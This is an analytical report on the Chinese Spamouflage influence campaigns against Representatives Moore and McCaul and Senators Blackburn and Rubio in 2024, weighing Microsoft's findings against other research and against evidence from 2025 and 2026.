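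US intelligence does not settle the matter either. On 23 September, before most or all of the activity against Blackburn and McCaul, ODNI stated that China was not using AI in operations aimed at election outcomes. On 21 October, it predicted that foreign influence efforts would intensify before the election and that some posts would likely be AI-generated or AI-enhanced. ODNI made that prediction about Russia, Iran and China together and did not mention any congressional candidate.

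### How well the earlier findings agree

Other researchers agree with Microsoft most closely about who was responsible. Graphika, The Washington Post, and Linvill and Warren all attributed the activity they studied to Spamouflage, while ODNI referred only to China. Graphika and the Post both built partly on other people's work, so these findings are not fully independent.

The sources agree less consistently about the targets. The Post had already found attacks on Moore and Rubio, and Linvill and Warren had studied those on Rubio in detail. Microsoft and the Post may have been looking at the same account in Moore's case, since both described antisemitic posts about his support for Israel. If so, they both confirmed the existence of a single set of posts.

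Nobody publicly documented the campaigns against Blackburn or McCaul before Microsoft. The timing explains this, so it is no reason to doubt Microsoft's account. Graphika published on 3 September, before either campaign began. The Post's data ended on 7 October, soon after the first attacks on Blackburn and about a week before those on McCaul. DFRLab named the same four politicians on 4 November, but it offered no separate data on these campaigns and may have been relying on Microsoft.

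Neither Graphika nor the Post found much of an audience for most Spamouflage posts, and Microsoft similarly found almost none for the attacks on Blackburn. The Post's view count for one Rubio video is more precise than anything Microsoft published about the four campaigns.

Microsoft says the candidates were attractive targets because they had all publicly denounced China. US intelligence had reached a similar view. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. warns about foreign efforts to sway American voters* (2024) quotes a mid-September advisory which judged that China was probably trying to "hinder candidates perceived to be particularly adversarial to Beijing". ODNI particularly emphasized Taiwan, which fits McCaul's case best.

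This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Many members of Congress have denounced China, and Microsoft did not explain why Spamouflage picked these four. It inferred the motive from the politicians' records, without any instructions or internal messages from the operators. The posts provide little evidence of the motive, because most of the accusations had nothing to do with China.

### Why only Republicans?

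All four politicians Microsoft identified as targets were Republicans, but intelligence officials had told ABC News earlier that month that China had targeted candidates from both parties.

Chance could account for part of the difference. Officials had spoken of "tens" of races, and Microsoft named three candidates, not counting Rubio, who was not running. If half of all the targets were Democrats and Microsoft had found its three at random, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were Republicans. Microsoft presumably did not find them at random, and the true share of Democrats is unknown.

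A difference in scope probably matters more. Microsoft described one network of fake accounts, while the intelligence agencies assessed all of China's efforts to influence these races. An official told the Post that those efforts included online influencers as well as social media accounts. Other Chinese operators could have targeted Democrats while Spamouflage concentrated on Republicans. The agencies may also have known of plans that never led to a public post.

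The choice of targets may partly reflect Republican control of the House in 2024. Republicans chaired its committees, so an operator looking for a powerful critic of China there would soon have found McCaul.

There is less evidence that Beijing simply wanted Democrats to win. Spamouflage promoted a Democrat in one of the four campaigns, but its posts about the presidential candidates favoured neither party.

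### Congress and the presidency

DFRLab described China as focusing on down-ballot races "instead of the presidential election". Microsoft wrote more cautiously that Chinese operations had taken "a new turn" and shifted their focus to several candidates and members of Congress.

DFRLab's description does not fit Spamouflage if focus means the number of posts. The Post counted about fifteen times as many posts about the presidential candidates as about Moore. The fake American personas that Graphika identified also attacked presidential candidates, as did Storm-1852, which Microsoft tracks separately.

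DFRLab's description is better supported as a claim about what China wanted. Microsoft judged that even Storm-1852 was not backing a candidate and was more likely trying to spread doubt and confusion. DFRLab's explanation, which is close to that of the intelligence agencies, is that Beijing had little to gain from either result because both parties were hostile to China.

Fear of exposure may also have played a part. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024) assesses that China wanted to denigrate American democracy without seeming to interfere in the presidential election, but that it might be more willing to meddle in certain congressional races. Disparaging every presidential candidate at once and opposing a particular senator would both fit this approach. The campaign against Blackburn is the clearest example of opposing a senator,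 because the operators offered voters an alternative.

Microsoft's claim of a "new turn" is harder to establish. MTAC traced the attacks on Rubio to 2022, and the intelligence agencies had reported Chinese efforts in a handful of races that year. The campaigns against Blackburn and McCaul were new, but a shift in focus would also mean that Spamouflage was devoting a larger share of its posts to Congress than before. Neither Microsoft nor the Post published the monthly post counts needed to show this.

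## Reactions, election results and later evidence, October 2024 to December 2026

The Chinese embassy in Washington denied Microsoft's findings the same day. Deccan Herald's *Chinese influence operation targets US down-ballot races, Microsoft says* (2024) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters that China "has no intention and will not interfere in the US election" and called such claims "full of malicious speculations". The embassy had dismissed Graphika's report in almost the same words seven weeks earlier. The denial is weak evidence against the findings, because Beijing would presumably have issued it whether or not they were true.

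Reuters also asked ODNI for comment. Fox Business' *CCP-linked antisemitic trolls are targeting down ballot Republicans in election influence operation* reports that ODNI pointed to an earlier general statement about Russia, Iran and China. The US government therefore neither confirmed nor disputed the four names.

### What the politicians and the press said

Each of the four politicians gave a reason for being targeted that fit their own record. Moore said the Chinese Communist Party was antisemitic and went after politicians who supported Israel. Blackburn thought China was retaliating for her opposition to TikTok, which she called its "number one surveillance weapon". McCaul considered the attacks a "badge of honor" for standing up to the party. Rubio said China wanted to target candidates "they view as anti-China", Yaffee reported in *Microsoft confirms Chinese disinformation operation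 targeting Rep. Barry Moore* for the Alabama site Yellowhammer News.

None of them offered evidence about the operators' motives, and being known as an enemy of Beijing carried little political risk for a Republican two weeks before an election. Moore also warned of China's "offensive cyber capabilities", although Microsoft had not reported any Chinese hacking of these campaigns. Moore's spokesperson, Madison Green, said the office was aware of the influence campaign, which it could have learned about from The Washington Post's story 13 days earlier.

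Some press coverage went well beyond what Microsoft reported. Yaffee repeated Reuters' phrase about an "army" of bots and applied it to voters in Alabama. For Moore, Microsoft had reported "at least one" account, plus an unstated number that spread its posts. The word "army" fits Spamouflage as a whole, which has thousands of accounts, but not the accounts Microsoft counted in these campaigns. 1819 News, another Alabama outlet, wrote that bots had spent months "bombarding" candidates like Moore and had left antisemitic comments throughout his own social media accounts. Microsoft had not said where the posts about Moore appeared.

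A Fox Business article referred to antisemitic posts about Moore, McCaul and Blackburn, but Microsoft reported antisemitic language only in the posts about Moore. Further down, the article quoted Microsoft's figures and its remark that engagement was low.

Better official figures might have prevented some of this. Six days after Microsoft's report, Max Lesser asked the US government to publish an estimate of reach whenever it disclosed a foreign operation. He warned against both overestimating and underestimating the threat. He was writing in *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (Lesser, 2024) for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China.

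### The results of 5 November 2024

All three candidates won easily. Moore took about 78 per cent of the vote in Alabama's First District and beat the Democrat, Tom Holmes, by about 57 points. Blackburn beat Gloria Johnson in Tennessee by about 64 per cent to 34. McCaul beat Theresa Boisseau in Texas's Tenth District by a similar margin. Rubio became secretary of state in January 2025.

Spamouflage could not plausibly have changed any of these results. Blackburn won by almost 900,000 votes, so the posts would have had to switch roughly 450,000 of her voters to Johnson. Neither The Washington Post nor Microsoft had found an audience anywhere near large enough for that. Moore's primary was close, but it ended months before the attacks began.

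The margins do not rule out that some voters changed their minds, and they are weak evidence of what the operators wanted. Operators trying to change control of Congress would have done better to target competitive seats, so the choice of these three suggests that they either had another purpose, such as punishing critics, or did not know which seats were competitive. Microsoft's evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

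### What engagement does not measure

Renée DiResta, who helped study foreign influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory until 2024, states the general rule that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she gives the example of six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. They produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 per cent) got no likes.

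A foreign government may be deliberately trying to damage a candidate even if almost nobody notices its operation. Likes and shares also do not measure intimidation, since the target can read an abusive post that nobody else has seen.

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had traced the attacks on Rubio, made a similar distinction two years later. According to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), he saw "no chance" that Spamouflage would sway a real political conversation, but thought it was more effective at suppressing information because its accounts "very frequently attack and harass" members of the Chinese diaspora. A senator with a press office is much harder to silence than a dissident with relatives in China, and the four politicians' public statements show no sign that the posts frightened them.

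Some influence operations try to persuade lawmakers directly, so they do not need a public audience. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) describes a campaign, paid for by an Israeli ministry from October 2023, in which about 600 fake accounts sent pro-Israel comments to at least 128 members of Congress. Microsoft did not report whether the Chinese accounts had written directly to any of their four targets.

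### Reviews after the election

The fullest early review came from Lesser's think tank, FDD, in a memo of 18 December 2024. FDD (2024) concluded that China had relied mainly on low-quality social media activity and had attacked both presidential candidates. It added a fifth Republican, Representative Young Kim of California, to Microsoft's list but did not describe the posts about her. Her inclusion suggests that Microsoft's list was incomplete, which is unsurprising if China targeted "tens" of races, as intelligence officials had said. It does not help explain why no Democrat had been named.

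According to FDD, the X accounts that Microsoft assigned to Storm-1852 belong to the cluster that many other researchers call Spamouflage. That supports counting Storm-1852's more popular posts as part of Spamouflage's record, but it would not make the four campaigns any more successful.

The memo is less useful for identifying who runs the network, because it cites a Rolling Stone reporter, Adam Rawnsley, for the link to the Ministry of Public Security and offers no new evidence.

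FDD said that AI had made it easier for Russia, Iran and China to produce content at scale but had not improved its quality. Spamouflage had used generative AI to make political cartoons, which drew little engagement, and FDD also found signs of automated text in the network's Facebook comments. These findings concern Spamouflage in general, and FDD did not report any AI-made content about Moore, Rubio, Blackburn, McCaul or Kim.

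FDD recommended that researchers publish technical indicators with their findings, as cybersecurity firms do with IP addresses and phishing email patterns, so that others can build on the work. This would address the main weakness of Microsoft's China section.

The German Marshall Fund, another think tank, published Sikora and Schafer's study in February 2025. The study describes one foreign operation for each state and the District of Columbia. The Alabama entry, on the campaign against Moore, repeats Microsoft's findings and adds no evidence. It classifies the operation as one that created "localized content", although Microsoft had not mentioned any local issue in the posts about Moore. China accounts for 14 of the 51 cases, but Sikora and Schafer say they chose the cases partly for variety, so the count does not measure how active China was.

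On the eve of the election, DFRLab reported that China's Central Propaganda Department had told propagandists to "localize" their material for foreign audiences. It also described a New York group tied to the United Front, the Communist Party's system for winning over people outside the party. The group had held a session to endorse a city council candidate. Such work relies on real people and community ties, so a search for fake accounts would miss it.

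A declassified US intelligence assessment could settle some of these questions. ODNI released one on the 2022 midterms thirteen months after the vote, but none on the 2024 election seems to have appeared by December 2026. Without one, the public cannot tell which candidates the agencies were referring to or whether Microsoft's four were among them.

### Profiles of lawmakers and proven uses of AI

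The most direct evidence of later Chinese interest in members of Congress comes from documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that develops AI tools for propaganda. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. They reportedly refer to profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. Such profiles could help an operator decide whom to attack and over what, but they don't show that anyone ran a campaign against those members. GoLaxy denied building a bot network, and no public evidence connects the company to the posts about Moore, Rubio, Blackburn and McCaul.

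There is firmer evidence that Spamouflage itself has used AI against politicians, though not American ones. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes AI-made images attacking Penpa Tsering, the head of the Tibetan government in exile. Some of the same Facebook profiles had taken part in a campaign against him in July 2022. The pictures in that campaign were visibly poorer, and DFRLab thought the operators had probably lacked AI image tools then. The network also praised his predecessor, Lobsang Sangay, in 2022, so it was already attacking one politician while praising another two years before it promoted Johnson against Blackburn.

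OpenAI could see the operators' requests to ChatGPT, which outside researchers cannot see. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Their users wrote in the simplified Chinese used in mainland China, hid their location with VPNs and asked for social media posts in English.

One group produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. It also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and used ChatGPT to edit work reports about building believable personas on Facebook. OpenAI judged that the group's members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The models refused the group's requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

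The other group asked for cartoons about US tariffs that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping. It also asked for colloquial comments in bulk, with a character limit. Some of the Chinese-language material used antisemitic tropes, including the claim that "Jewish capital" manipulates public opinion, similar to the Spamouflage posts about Moore's supposed Jewish backers. The users' vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked.

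OpenAI did not attribute either group to Spamouflage, and the campaigns it described were not aimed at members of Congress. The findings show that Chinese operators now ask AI models for the kind of short, informal post that would be hard to recognize as AI-written from a screenshot, but not whether anyone did so in October 2024. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, and it had reported in February 2026 that Chinese operations of this kind emphasized Chinese models run on local machines.

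Despite better tools, most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

### X's disclosure of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which 200 had posted about data centres and energy policy. X said in a statement quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* that some of the posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not say who ran the accounts or how many people had seen the posts. The headline of Nitzberg (2026), *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, stated the foreign link more firmly than X,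 which had called the accounts "suspected" Chinese fakes.

The reaction resembled the "army" coverage of 2024. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, said that foreign operations to divide Americans had "been working", and Senator Ted Cruz agreed. DiResta objected that politicians were treating 200 accounts in a larger network as if all 200,000 were manufacturing opposition to data centres. The 200 were 0.1 per cent of the network, and X did not explain what the other accounts had been doing. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

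DiResta thought that OpenAI and X had probably caught parts of the same network. Both companies have a commercial interest in the data-centre debate, and in earlier years platforms often gave their data to outside researchers to check. X's announcement is good evidence that many suspected Chinese accounts existed in 2026, but it provides no new evidence about attacks on particular lawmakers.

### The 2026 midterms

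Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that a classified assessment sent to Congress in October 2026 found that China was again making targeted efforts to influence an American election (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes did not name any targets. He and Senator Mark Warner said that no country was trying to tamper with votes or election systems.

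On 29 October 2026, Sarah Cook, who studies Chinese media influence, wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* that public reporting had not identified Chinese influence activity aimed at the elections. She cautioned that researchers had barely examined two channels, the messaging app WeChat and Chinese AI models used by American developers. She also listed five races with prominent critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In a later article, *How China Might Target US Midterms* (2026), she again presented WeChat and the Chinese model DeepSeek as tools Beijing could use, but neither article described a known operation.

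The day after Cook's first article, Graphika reported that it had found Spamouflage accounts on X posing as American voters and questioning the integrity of elections, with tactics much like those of 2024. Four accounts with a Spamouflage history were promoting personas styled as Trump supporters. Another account, which appeared to replace one that had been removed, had attacked Democratic Party leaders during the October 2025 government shutdown. So the network also attacks Democrats in Congress, at least as party leaders, though Microsoft's 2024 list contained none.

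The largest account Graphika flagged had more than 200,000 followers. It presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but had begun posting pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked it or its owner had sold it. Because the account built its following as a culture blog, its follower count is a poor guide to how many Americans read its political posts. The Associated Press story on these findings, as carried by ABC News, does not mention attacks on individual congressional candidates or any use of AI. The Chinese embassy again denied interfering.

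Fewer government bodies can now check such findings. The Trump administration has disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and cut back ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center and the election work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. FDD had wanted to keep all three funded. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, has also closed.
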